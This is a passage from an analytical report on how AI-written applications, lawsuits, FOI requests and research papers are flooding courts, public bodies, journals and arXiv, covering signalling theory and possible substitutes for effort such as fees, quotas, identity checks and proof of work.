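New cases in Hesse fell in 2023 and again slightly in 2024, and the sustained rise began only in the second quarter of 2025. This timing makes it harder to attribute the surge simply to ChatGPT's release. People may have needed time to discover what chatbots could do for them, and the chatbots improved in the meantime, but the delay still needs explaining. The surge also started from a low level. Hesse had received 27,879 cases in 2018, when hospitals and health insurers were disputing bills, and new cases nationally fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, according to VdK (2026), a German social-welfare association.

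Judges can see the extra length on the page, and AI very probably explains much of it. AI probably also contributed to the jump in urgent applications, but nobody has measured how much of that jump is due to AI rather than to hardship and policy.

### American courts and British public bodies

Researchers at MIT and the University of Southern California analysed 4.5 million civil lawsuits in American federal courts from 2005 to 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Suits by people without a lawyer have nearly doubled since ChatGPT became popular, and one complaint in five now contains AI-generated text.

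Going by these two figures, AI may not be the only cause of the increase. If there are now 200 such suits for every 100 before, and a fifth of them, 40, contain AI text, then those 40 account for less than half of the extra 100, even if none of them would have been filed without AI. AI's true contribution could be smaller, since some of those 40 plaintiffs would have sued anyway. It could be larger, because a person can ask a chatbot whether a case is worth bringing and how to file it, and then write the complaint without AI.

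The clearest official evidence in Britain concerns freedom-of-information requests. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that public bodies have told the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates access to public information, that AI-written requests are becoming more numerous and more complex. Some misquote the law or need a lot of clarification before staff can start on them. Requests to central government have reached record numbers. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies amid surge in AI-generated FOI* quotes the regulator's description of requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands".

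Complaints show a similar pattern. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* described an "AI clog" in British public bodies. They were receiving more and longer complaints, which many public servants blamed on chatbots, and caseworkers had more work but no extra budget. As in Germany, staff can judge how a complaint reads better than whether its sender would have complained without help.

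### Research papers

Academic journals also relied on the effort of writing to limit submissions. Dahl, who manages the submission platform ScholarOne, reports that its journals received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth the year before was 17%.

Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals, rising 81% at those with fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, compared with 20% at those with more than 1,500. Dahl notes that this could happen if authors were sending hasty AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, but also if researchers in growing fields were finding new places to publish. Grouping journals by their 2025 numbers may also exaggerate the growth of the smallest, because that group will include some that had a poor year or had only just opened, and many of those would have grown anyway.

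Evidence from one journal ties the growth more closely to AI. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes a study in which Gartenberg and colleagues ran submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, through an AI-text detector. Submissions had risen by 42% since ChatGPT's release. Papers with more AI text accounted for all the growth, while the number with little or none had fallen. By February 2026, most submissions were written at least partly with AI.

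Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is driving the increase, but the same pattern could arise if something else were. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers, all written by people, and now receives 142. If 60 of the usual authors and all 42 newcomers now use AI, the detector will classify 40 papers as human-written and 102 as AI-assisted. Those counts would be the same whether the newcomers came because AI had made writing easier or because their universities had started requiring more publications. Easier writing is still the more natural explanation for a rise that began soon after chatbots arrived, though Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge that backlogs, productivity and the journal's reputation could have contributed.

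### When is the extra material any good?

Much of the AI-written material that institutions receive is poorly written. At *Organization Science*, papers with more AI text scored worse on standard measures of readability and used more jargon. In Germany, the judges' association NRV (2026) says that AI-written filings are often only partly relevant and sometimes contain fabrications, but that courts must still check them carefully. Bad material also takes longer to reject when it looks respectable. According to DSHR's Blog, Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of the preprint server arXiv, told *Nature* that moderators often cannot recognise worthless AI papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

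A badly written filing can still contain a good claim. If a jobcentre wrongly refuses a tenant rent money, it still owes that money even if the tenant's filing is forty pages long and cites three rulings that don't exist. Sell reports that about a third of the lawsuits against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of the formal objections. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because of a mistake or omission by the authority.

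It is too early to know whether the newer claims are weaker. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024 and 26.34% in 2022, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The decline is small and started before the surge. Ordinary claims often take more than a year, so many of those decided in 2025 must have been filed before the surge.

Dahl's figures suggest that journals are receiving more papers worth publishing as well as more that are not. Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections, which editors make without sending the paper to reviewers, grew by 72%, while all decisions grew by 43%. The number of desk rejections per accepted paper rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Together, these figures imply that acceptances also rose, by about 17%. Unless editors lowered their standards, some of the additional papers were worth publishing.

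A surge in submissions causes different problems depending on whether the submissions are valid. Suppose the volunteers on a software project used to receive ten reports of security flaws a week and now receive a hundred. If ninety describe flaws that do not exist, the volunteers need a quick way to discard them. If all hundred flaws are real, better filtering does not help, because someone has to fix each one, and users remain exposed until then.

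Benefits offices can run out of money when people who were already entitled to benefits start to claim them, even if staff process every application quickly. The flooding survey notes that many services budget on the assumption that only some of those entitled will claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, bases its forecasts on past take-up.

### How much strain so far?

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* judges the effects so far to be moderate. It reports overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but less disruption than earlier mass-comment campaigns caused. The more serious cases include German social court suits, Dutch objections to property valuations, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. In these services, a successful submission is worth money or obliges the state to act, and the difficulty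 of applying had been the main limit on the number of submissions.

The German figures for 2025 are broadly consistent with this. Hesse's social courts had no more judicial posts than the year before, yet closed 8% more cases, and their backlog grew by only 2%. Duisburg's backlog grew by 4%. New cases per full-time judge there rose by 21%, partly because the court had 6% less judicial staff time, but this only returned the load to roughly its 2020 level.

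The average duration of ordinary claims in Duisburg fell from 14.8 months to 13.65, but this is weak evidence that the court was coping well. The average covers only cases that ended during the year, and many of those began before the surge. Urgent cases are a better guide because they end within weeks. They took 1.65 months in Duisburg, up from 1.6 the year before, while in Hesse the time fell from 1.5 months to 1.2. Judges were evidently still keeping up with urgent cases, but they may have put other cases aside to do so.

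The survey's yearly figures stop at 2025, before the sharper increases in Germany. If Hesse's courts kept receiving cases at the rate of early 2026 and closed as many as in 2025, their backlog would grow in a year by about 4,700 cases, or 18%, to around 31,000. That would still be well below the 36,108 cases waiting at the end of 2019.

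## Was effort ever a good filter?

The harm from a surge in applications depends partly on whom the effort of applying used to keep out. If a long form mostly discouraged people with weak claims, it helped the office sort strong claims from weak ones. If it mostly discouraged people who were ill, busy or unsure of their English, the office loses little when the form becomes easy to complete.

### When a costly step separates people

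The economist Michael Spence set out the standard theory of signalling in 1973. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but can see something that took effort to produce, such as a degree or a carefully written letter. The signal is informative if able people can produce it with less effort than others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes the result as one in which every worker could improve their chances by trying harder, but only abler workers find it worthwhile.

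A step can also sort people who find it equally burdensome, if they value the reward differently. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) makes this argument about *ordeals*, such as queues and tedious forms, that claimants must go through to get a benefit. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces a claimant's wellbeing by 11 units keeps the second person away and leaves the first with a gain of 89. The 11 units are a pure loss, since nobody receives them.

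Both kinds of sorting can fail when the step becomes easy. In an invented example, a city offers 100 training places, each worth $1,000 to the recipient. There are 100 suitable people and 300 unsuitable ones, and the city cannot tell them apart. It asks for a detailed work plan and draws lots if more than 100 people submit one. Unsuitable people need more time to write the plan because they have to learn the subject first.

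| | Suitable person | Unsuitable person |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the plan before AI | $400 | $1,500 |
| Result of applying, if sure of a place | Gains $600 | Loses $500 |
| Cost of the plan with AI | $40 | $150 |
| Average result of applying, if all 400 apply | Gains $210 | Gains $100 |

Before AI, only the suitable people apply. With AI, all 400 people apply, each has a one-in-four chance, and on average only 25 places go to suitable people. The plan still costs an unsuitable person almost four times as much, so Spence's condition on costs still holds. But a place is now worth more than either cost, so the plan keeps nobody out. The ordeal fails in the same way. If it costs 1.1 units instead of 11, the person who gains only 10 from the payment will claim it too.

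The city could ask for a plan ten times as demanding, which would bring the costs back to $400 and $1,500. This works only if AI cuts both groups' costs by the same proportion. If AI lets anyone write the plan for $40, a longer plan also costs both groups the same, so no length separates them. Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap. In two field experiments on cover letters, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most. The improved letters did not win more interviews, because the gains were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

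### What a proposal told an employer

Galdin and Silbert tested whether writing had worked as a signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an AI model score about 1.6 million of the written proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each fitted the job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for fit. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged less than a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

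Even that small effort was informative. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. The same worker scored higher after spending longer on a proposal, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By 2024, the advantage of a better proposal had fallen from $26 to about $15. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took more time tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike, but a high score no longer predicted a five-star job. The time spent on a proposal still predicted one, but employers cannot see how long an applicant took.

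These figures compare the market before and after ChatGPT, and AI may also have changed the coding work itself. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the pre-ChatGPT data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because the less able workers also had lower costs.

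Nobody has observed those shifts in hiring. The simulation also removes more information than the real market had lost, since employers in 2024 still favoured better proposals to some extent. The size of the effect depends on the setting. On this site, more able workers tend to have higher costs, so they lose out when employers choose by price, and visible details such as reputation account for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also found that cover letters on Freelancer became less informative, and they warn that the harm could be greater in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the letter.

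Even before AI, proposals were an imperfect filter. In the model, the correlation between a proposal's score and the worker's ability was 0.55, so the score could account for about 30% of the variation in ability.

### Essays that readers no longer trust

Admissions essays show how readers react when they suspect an applicant skipped the effort. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. The programme banned generative AI from 2023, but a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written in 56% of applications in 2025. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans. The detector flagged almost no applications from before ChatGPT, so false alarms are probably rare.

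The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants gained most. Yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to get in than similar applicants without them. Each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, or about 3.5 points for the average AI user, who submitted 2.3 of them. When Isley and colleagues also adjusted for essay quality, the gap grew to about 6 points. They adjusted for hundreds of characteristics, but applicants who used AI may have differed in ways the files did not record.

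The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty for using AI had to come from readers' impressions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would find the AI-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. After adjusting for suspicion and quality, the researchers detected no effect of actual AI authorship on ratings. The study's detector did not classify about a third of the suspected essays as AI-written, so some applicants who wrote their own essays probably received lower ratings too.

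Isley and colleagues compared essays with admission decisions rather than with students' later performance, so their results cannot show whether a well-written essay identified a good student before AI.

### When people with good claims give up

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that ordeals could direct benefits to the right people because those who can earn more value their time more and drop out first. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, show that the opposite can happen when the burden is mental. A complicated form is most likely to deter people who struggle with forms, and they may be the ones who most need the money.

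Deshpande and Li studied the closure of 118 American Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions. They compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas that lost theirs several years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%.

Their figures imply that examiners had approved about half of all applicants. For every 100 people who applied before the closure, roughly 50 received benefits; afterwards, 90 applied and 42 received them. If examiners' standards and the quality of the remaining applications stayed the same, about eight of the ten people who gave up would have been approved. The number would be lower if some of those who still applied did so without help and were rejected because they lacked a medical record.

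The closures discouraged people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions most. Deshpande and Li estimate that the social costs were 5.4 times the benefits if the government's standard of disability determines who is deserving, but that the closures did more good than harm if only people with the most severe conditions are.

They also cite two field experiments in which hassle kept out less needy people. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues found that making households apply for welfare in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, deterred richer households more than poorer ones. In the United States, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo offered probably eligible households help with applying for food benefits. People who enrolled after this offer were healthier, on average, and received smaller payments than those who enrolled without it. A chatbot that fills in forms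 resembles both this help and the help the closed offices used to give, so it is unclear from this evidence whether it would bring in needier or less needy people.

### The case for easier claims

The strength of the case for AI help depends on what the reviewer needs to know. On Freelancer, a careful proposal was evidence of how well someone would do the job. A benefits office can't tell from a well-written letter whether the state owes the writer money, but it can check the claim against rent, income and medical records. In such cases, the effort of applying limited the number of claims but did little to show which were valid. AI can then help people who had a good claim but lacked time, a lawyer or a good command of the language. Galdin and Silbert similarly distinguish between writing to persuade, where making writing easier can destroy information, and writing to inform, where it may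 improve it.

Another argument is that richer applicants could already buy the effort. Müller (2026), drawing on almost four decades of applying for and evaluating research grants, reports in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* that some consultants advertise a 65% success rate for one European Union grant scheme, about three times the average. These are the firms' own claims, and the firms may choose strong clients, but a polished proposal was never proof that the researchers had written it themselves. Some students likewise had help from teachers and mentors. AI gives people without such help a cheap substitute.

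The benefit to valid claimants could disappear if offices cannot keep up. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in disability applications to congestion at neighbouring offices and only 4% to longer drives. A surge in AI-written claims could cause similar congestion and discourage people with valid claims, including those who do not use AI. Readers' suspicion can also reduce the benefit. The international applicants whose essays improved most were the heaviest users of AI, so they were the most exposed to the penalty from that suspicion.

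### Should reviewers ignore polish?

Müller warns that polish becomes a weaker sign of competence as AI makes it easier to produce, while evaluators go on rewarding it. Bichler and Gopal study this problem in their model of a journal. Authors divide their effort between *substance*, the work that determines what a paper establishes, and *presentation*. The model compares the journal with a platform that runs the same technical checks but endorses nothing. Counting only substantive work, the journal gets more of it from authors than the platform does if

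(reviewers' reward for polish) / (reviewers' reward for substance) < κ/ρ.

Here κ measures how much effort polishing takes, and ρ measures how strongly polishing and research compete for an author's time. If κ falls while ρ stays the same, the threshold falls too. Reviewers whose taste for good writing was harmless can then start to do harm without changing their habits, because the same reward now leads authors to polish far more and do less research.

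In a version of the model with only genuine authors, reviewers who want the best estimate of a paper's substance may give polish more weight when it becomes easier to produce. Abler authors produce more of both substance and polish, so polish remains a clue to substance, and making it easier lets them pull further ahead. In one numerical example, cutting the effort that polish takes by a fifth raises its relative weight from 0.28 to 0.46 and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Authors go from doing 5.6% more substantive work for the journal than for the platform to doing 1.9% less. Bichler and Gopal stress that such a reversal requires polish to take far less effort than substance, and in their main illustration the weight never crosses the threshold.

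A journal can do better by committing to ignore polish, for example with a review form that asks about the contribution and the evidence before any overall recommendation. The journal then judges individual papers a little less accurately, but authors can no longer win an endorsement by polishing. The commitment becomes more valuable as polishing gets easier, because authors would otherwise shift more effort from research to polish. In one set of figures, the gain in output rises about a hundredfold as the difficulty of polishing falls from 2 to 0.3.

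Employers on Freelancer, by contrast, gave less weight to good proposals. The model can produce this response too, if enough submissions are worthless papers more polished than the average genuine one.

The result about harm depends heavily on ρ. If a chatbot can polish a paper without taking any of the author's time, ρ is zero and cheaper polish no longer reduces substantive work. If κ halves but ρ falls to a quarter of its value, the threshold doubles, and the journal can tolerate reviewers who care more about polish. Chatbots save time as well as money, so κ and ρ probably fall together. Bichler and Gopal accept that cheaper writing does not necessarily reduce substantive work.

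### How an endorsement can suddenly lose its value

Bichler and Gopal define a journal's credibility as the share of genuine contributions among the papers it endorses. Worthless papers lower this share when reviewers accept some by mistake, and they lengthen the wait for everyone. Some good authors then stop submitting, which lowers credibility again and drives away more good authors.

The numerical example assumes that reviewers endorse worthless papers as often as genuine ones. The table scales the example's figures up to whole papers per period.

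| Worthless papers reaching reviewers | Genuine papers submitted | Genuine share of endorsements | Journal collapses if genuine papers fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 91% | About 1 |
| 40 | 73 | 65% | About 6 or 7 |
| 68 | 29 | 30% | 29 |
| More than 68 | 0 | 0% | Already collapsed |

Genuine submissions decline gradually until worthless papers reach about 68, then drop from 29 to none, because the endorsement is no longer worth the wait however many good authors submit. A journal can also collapse with fewer worthless papers. With 40, a scandal that briefly cut genuine submissions to five would start a decline that continued after the scandal passed, because each author would see too few others submitting.

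The collapse happens only if reviewers endorse some worthless papers. If they recognised every worthless paper, the journal would have longer queues but keep its credibility. The model also holds review capacity and the rate of mistaken endorsements fixed, although a real journal might recruit more reviewers or tell them to be stricter as standards slipped. It assumes that worthless papers come from mass producers rather than from authors who also do good work, and that AI does not make it easier to come up with an original idea and interpret the results. Bichler and Gopal also examine review scores from a machine-learning conference, but those data do not measure the effects of easier writing.

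The model has only one journal and one alternative to it. If there were several journals, many authors who left a failing journal would submit to another. The loss to research would then depend on how much less the new journal rewarded substantive work.

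## What can replace effort as a limit?

An institution that can no longer rely on effort to limit applications can discourage them in other ways or increase its capacity to handle them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* groups governments' options this way. Governments can discourage applications by making them harder to submit, through fees, rate limits or compulsory appointments, or by making success worth less, for example by cutting a benefit. They can increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or processing cases with AI.

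Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the survey's 84 cases. They made applying harder in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced AI tools in 21. The researchers expect such measures to stop most surges, but they base this on earlier surges and did not measure whether the new responses worked. They also find that the fastest remedies tend to be the least fair. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, but the fee deters poorer people most. A redesign could avoid this but can take years. The researchers think governments may fall back on restrictions because nothing else will be ready when a surge arrives.

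### Fees and deposits

A fee can still limit requests when AI makes them easier to write, because AI does not make the fee easier to pay. In 2025, the Australian government proposed bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones, and opponents in parliament called its changes undemocratic. A fee high enough to stop someone who sends hundreds of automated requests may also stop a pensioner who sends one. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

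In the invented city that offers 100 training places worth $1,000 each, AI has cut the cost of the required work plan to $40 for suitable people and $150 for unsuitable ones. The city would have to charge more than $850 to keep out every unsuitable person and less than $960 to keep the suitable ones. A fee of $900 would do both, but it would leave a suitable person only $60 better off.

A refundable deposit would waste less of the benefit. If the city takes $900 and returns it to everyone who completes the course, a suitable person who finishes gains $960, while an unsuitable person who expects to fail still stays away. But applicants need to have $900, and the city has to judge fairly who has completed the course. A benefits office that refunded deposits on valid claims would receive fewer weak claims, but it would still have to examine each claim, and each would take just as long to assess.

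Governments can also make bulk filing unprofitable. Dutch lawmakers stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. This costs property owners nothing directly, although some may lose a service they relied on.

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, uses a penalty that works somewhat like a forfeited deposit. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv's scientific director says the penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that do not exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that after the year, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will. Careful authors give up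 nothing in advance, but the penalty will catch fewer people as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, in every subject. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains why. Before AI, there was a "practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators stepped in only when someone went well above it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it works out what authors should now do and improves its moderation tools.

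arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last figure led to almost 9,000 support tickets. 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled. arXiv also complained of thin papers and of "salami papers", in which authors slice one study into several. Rejected papers count towards the quota because moderators have to spend time on them too.

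arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to estimate how many papers would have arrived without the cap, but the cap did not reverse the trend.

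One possible reason is that the cap affects only people who would otherwise submit more than two papers in a month. If most of the growth comes from people who submit one or two, the cap does not affect that growth. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so a group of five could post ten papers a month if each member submitted two. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the cap in this way.

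The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepts at most six grant applications a year from any principal investigator, including those who share the role. It announced this cap in its July 2025 notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, after finding that some people had sent more than 40 applications in a single round. Because the cap counts every leader of a joint project, teams cannot get around it by taking turns as the named leader. But it can also block a joint application from a junior researcher whose senior partner has already used all six.

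Avasthi (2026) objects that under arXiv's cap, moderators' time determines how much science enters the record. Someone with automated laboratory equipment and AI agents can get from a question to a result in days, but a third paper in a month has to wait whether it is good or bad. The cap does let authors, who know their own work, choose which two papers to send. But if much of the new material is good, a permanent cap would delay useful results to protect a moderation system that arXiv could have expanded.

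### How a quota moves the pressure

As *Flow-by-Flow* argues, a cap on the number of submissions gives people a reason to put more into each one, which can leave reviewers with as much work as before. Suppose 200 applicants each send an office three files a month, and its staff have 500 hours to read them, or 50 minutes per file. A cap of one file per applicant would give staff two and a half hours per file, but they would save no time if each file took three times as long to read.

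| | Files | Hours per file | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Limit of two each, files unchanged | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Limit of two each, contents of the third file moved into the other two | 400 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Limit of two each, AI makes every file twice as heavy as at first | 400 | 2 | 800 |

The limit reduces moderators' work only if the files stay about the same length. But longer files are not always worse. If the third file was just another part of the same study, a moderator may prefer to read the whole study once.

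An office can also limit length. Some letters to German social courts have run to more than 4,000 pages, which a page limit would stop. But applicants can then fit more into each page, as the history of patents suggests. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth and for each page beyond the thirty-fifth. After it introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices have charged for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions have grown longer for two decades. The United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a stricter limit on claims in 2007 but withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

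AI makes this kind of substitution easier. A person might need days to cut a fifty-page specification to fifteen pages without narrowing its scope, but language models now do this routinely.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a score that combines several counts, so that an applicant who reduces one cannot easily shift the work to another. The office divides each count by the usual figure for the field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. A patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual number of claims but fewer pages and references than usual scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Applicants who score above a threshold have to meet an extra requirement before review.

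Nobody has tried the score in practice. In a simulation, the typical first year of overload was year 5 when only the review staff was strengthened, and year 8 when the score and a quota were used together. If applicants learned to get round the score within about six years, the combination beat extra staff in fewer than half the runs. These figures depend on assumed growth rates. The quota alone was more dependable. As long as running it took no resources from review, it never did worse than strengthening the staff, and it prevented overload for all 30 simulated years if submissions did not become heavier.

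Structured forms also limit how much people can write, and they let software check the entries. But a person whose circumstances fit none of the boxes may struggle to explain them, and rebuilding a service around forms can take years. All 13 redesigns in the flooding survey were small, such as a South Korean service for checking whether case numbers are genuine. Forms also do little to stop AI agents that can operate websites.

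### Identity and presence

*Flow-by-Flow* treats quotas and identity checks as inseparable, because people can get round a quota by opening more accounts, and an identity check alone does not limit how much anyone sends. Without identity checks, an office has only crude ways to tell people apart. Japanese authorities, for example, used internet addresses to block submissions to a consultation, which can also shut out other people on the same network.

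The flooding researchers recommend connecting digital identity to the most exposed services. This would let an office enforce limits automatically and fill in details the state already holds, which would make honest applications easier. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. The change would disadvantage people who lack the necessary documents or devices, and those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

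People whose identity has been verified can still send very long submissions. South Korea has a mandatory digital identity system, yet the survey includes its online civil courts because filings there became longer or more complex. The survey does not record a rise in the number of filings. This is only one case, but it is what one would expect if identity checks limit the number of submissions but not their length or complexity.

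arXiv has also asked established researchers to vouch for newcomers. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a university or similar institution. Now an established arXiv author in the same field has to endorse them, according to Library Learning Space (2026). This replaces a simple check with independent-party friction, since the endorser can refuse, and it is hardest on people who know nobody in the field. arXiv was trying to stop fraudulent papers rather than reduce the total, which passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March and went on rising.

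Requiring someone else's approval can shift the work to the approver. In 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already been peer reviewed, and The Decoder reports that other fields may follow. Journals and conferences then have to read these papers, and many journals also face a surge in submissions.

An office can instead require applicants to appear in person, so that every application takes some of a person's time. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a version for submissions that exceed the normal limits. The applicant shows identification at an office, waits there, shows it again and receives a code that admits one submission. The wait might be two hours, or longer for a heavier submission. Someone can generate 100,000 drafts with AI for very little money, but they would have to wait once for each one they submitted this way.

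Waiting deters people who send many low-value submissions, but it hardly affects someone with a valuable one. Suppose an applicant expects to gain $10,000 and can pay someone $30 an hour to wait. Even if the submission is heavy enough to double the wait, the applicant would give up only if the basic wait exceeded 166 hours. A disabled applicant, or one who lives far from an office, might give up after two. The studies of welfare applicants in Indonesia and disability applicants in the United States had opposite results on whether such hurdles mainly deter the needy. *Flow-by-Flow* does not recommend the scheme as it stands.

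### Making computers pay

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to limit junk email without charging senders money or taking up their time. As Ohm and Frankle explain, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle before the recipient's server accepted a message. Someone who sent a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice, but the puzzles would overwhelm a spammer who sent thousands a minute. Bitcoin later adopted this method, called proof of work, for a different purpose.

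In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected that no single level of difficulty would stop spammers and spare everyone else. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard to hold back spammers who used hijacked computers. They then looked at email traffic from a large internet provider and found that puzzles that hard would also stop many legitimate senders.

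Some invented figures show the problem. If each email requires a ten-second puzzle, one computer can send 8,640 emails a day, and a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers can send about 86 million. To limit the spammer to one million a day, or 100 per computer, each puzzle must take 864 seconds, which is more than 14 minutes. A person who sends 30 emails a day then needs over seven hours of computing, and a club that writes to its 1,000 members needs ten days.

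An institution has the same problem if it responds to AI by demanding longer essays or more supporting documents. Applicants with good AI tools can meet the new demand in minutes, while those who write for themselves have to do all the extra work. Raising the requirement further widens this gap, and each improvement in AI makes the requirement easier to meet. Effort is therefore a poor limit on people whose machines can supply it. Money, a verified identity and a person's presence are different because a faster computer doesn't produce more of them.

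### AI on the receiving side

Officials can also use AI to get through more cases. British officials have used it to analyse the sentiment of large numbers of comments on local plans, and Brazilian officials have used it to detect fake medical certificates. Most of the tools in the flooding survey handle one step of a process. The researchers think wider use could let an office process many more cases, but laws often forbid fully automated decisions.

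AI triage requires little extra effort from applicants, but it harms the people it misjudges. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a test in which widely used AI-text detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers. The detector in the American admissions study raised few false alarms, so accuracy depends heavily on the tool. Even with a perfect detector, a benefits office would learn only whether a person or an AI wrote a claim, not whether the claim was valid.

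If submissions keep growing, a one-off gain in reviewing capacity only delays overload. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that, if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by just 2.6 years. Reviewers can keep up permanently only if their capacity grows as fast as the load. Staff numbers are unlikely to grow that fast, but the capacity of AI tools might. *Flow-by-Flow* argues, however, that an accountable person still has to check the AI's work, so the time people have for checking remains the limit. This argument is strongest where a mistake could do serious harm and no mechanical test can reveal it.

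### Speed, fairness and better AI

| Substitute | How soon it can start | Who bears most of the cost | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Quickly, where the office already takes payments | Poorer applicants | Little |
| Refundable deposit | Fairly quickly, once there are rules for refunds | People without savings | Little, if reviewers judge correctly |
| Quota with verified identity | Quickly, where an identity system exists | Honest people with many submissions, and people without documents | The number stays limited, but submissions get denser |
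| Appearing in person | Quickly, where there are offices and staff | People who are disabled, live far away or cannot take time off | Little |
| Length limit | Quickly | People with complicated cases | Weakens it, because AI can compress text |
| Structured form | Often years | People whose case does not fit the form | Makes it easier to fill in, but also easier to process |
| AI triage | Quickly for single steps, slowly for whole decisions | People whom the tool misjudges | Strengthens it, but also helps applicants |
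| Proof of work | Fairly quickly | People with little computing power | Little directly, but faster computers weaken it |

For a journal or a preprint server, a quota with verified identity is probably the best quick measure. It requires nothing of most authors, and wealthy authors can't buy a larger allowance. Preparing before a surge, as the research on flooding advises, matters most for public services, because an office that already has an identity system and knows which limits are lawful doesn't have to resort to a fee.

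Courts have less freedom, because they cannot easily tell a tenant who has already brought two cases this year to wait until January. Instead, appeal courts limit the length of briefs, and lawyers certify by signature that their claims have support. In some places, a person with a record of abusive lawsuits needs a judge's permission to file another without a lawyer. This requirement stops some bad cases early, but a judge has to spend time deciding each request.

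## Does a waiting period still protect when one side works faster?

A waiting period gives people time to notice a plan, examine it, object to it or prepare for its effects. How closely they can examine it depends on how many people do the reading and how much they have to read:

attention per item = days × reviewer hours per day / items.

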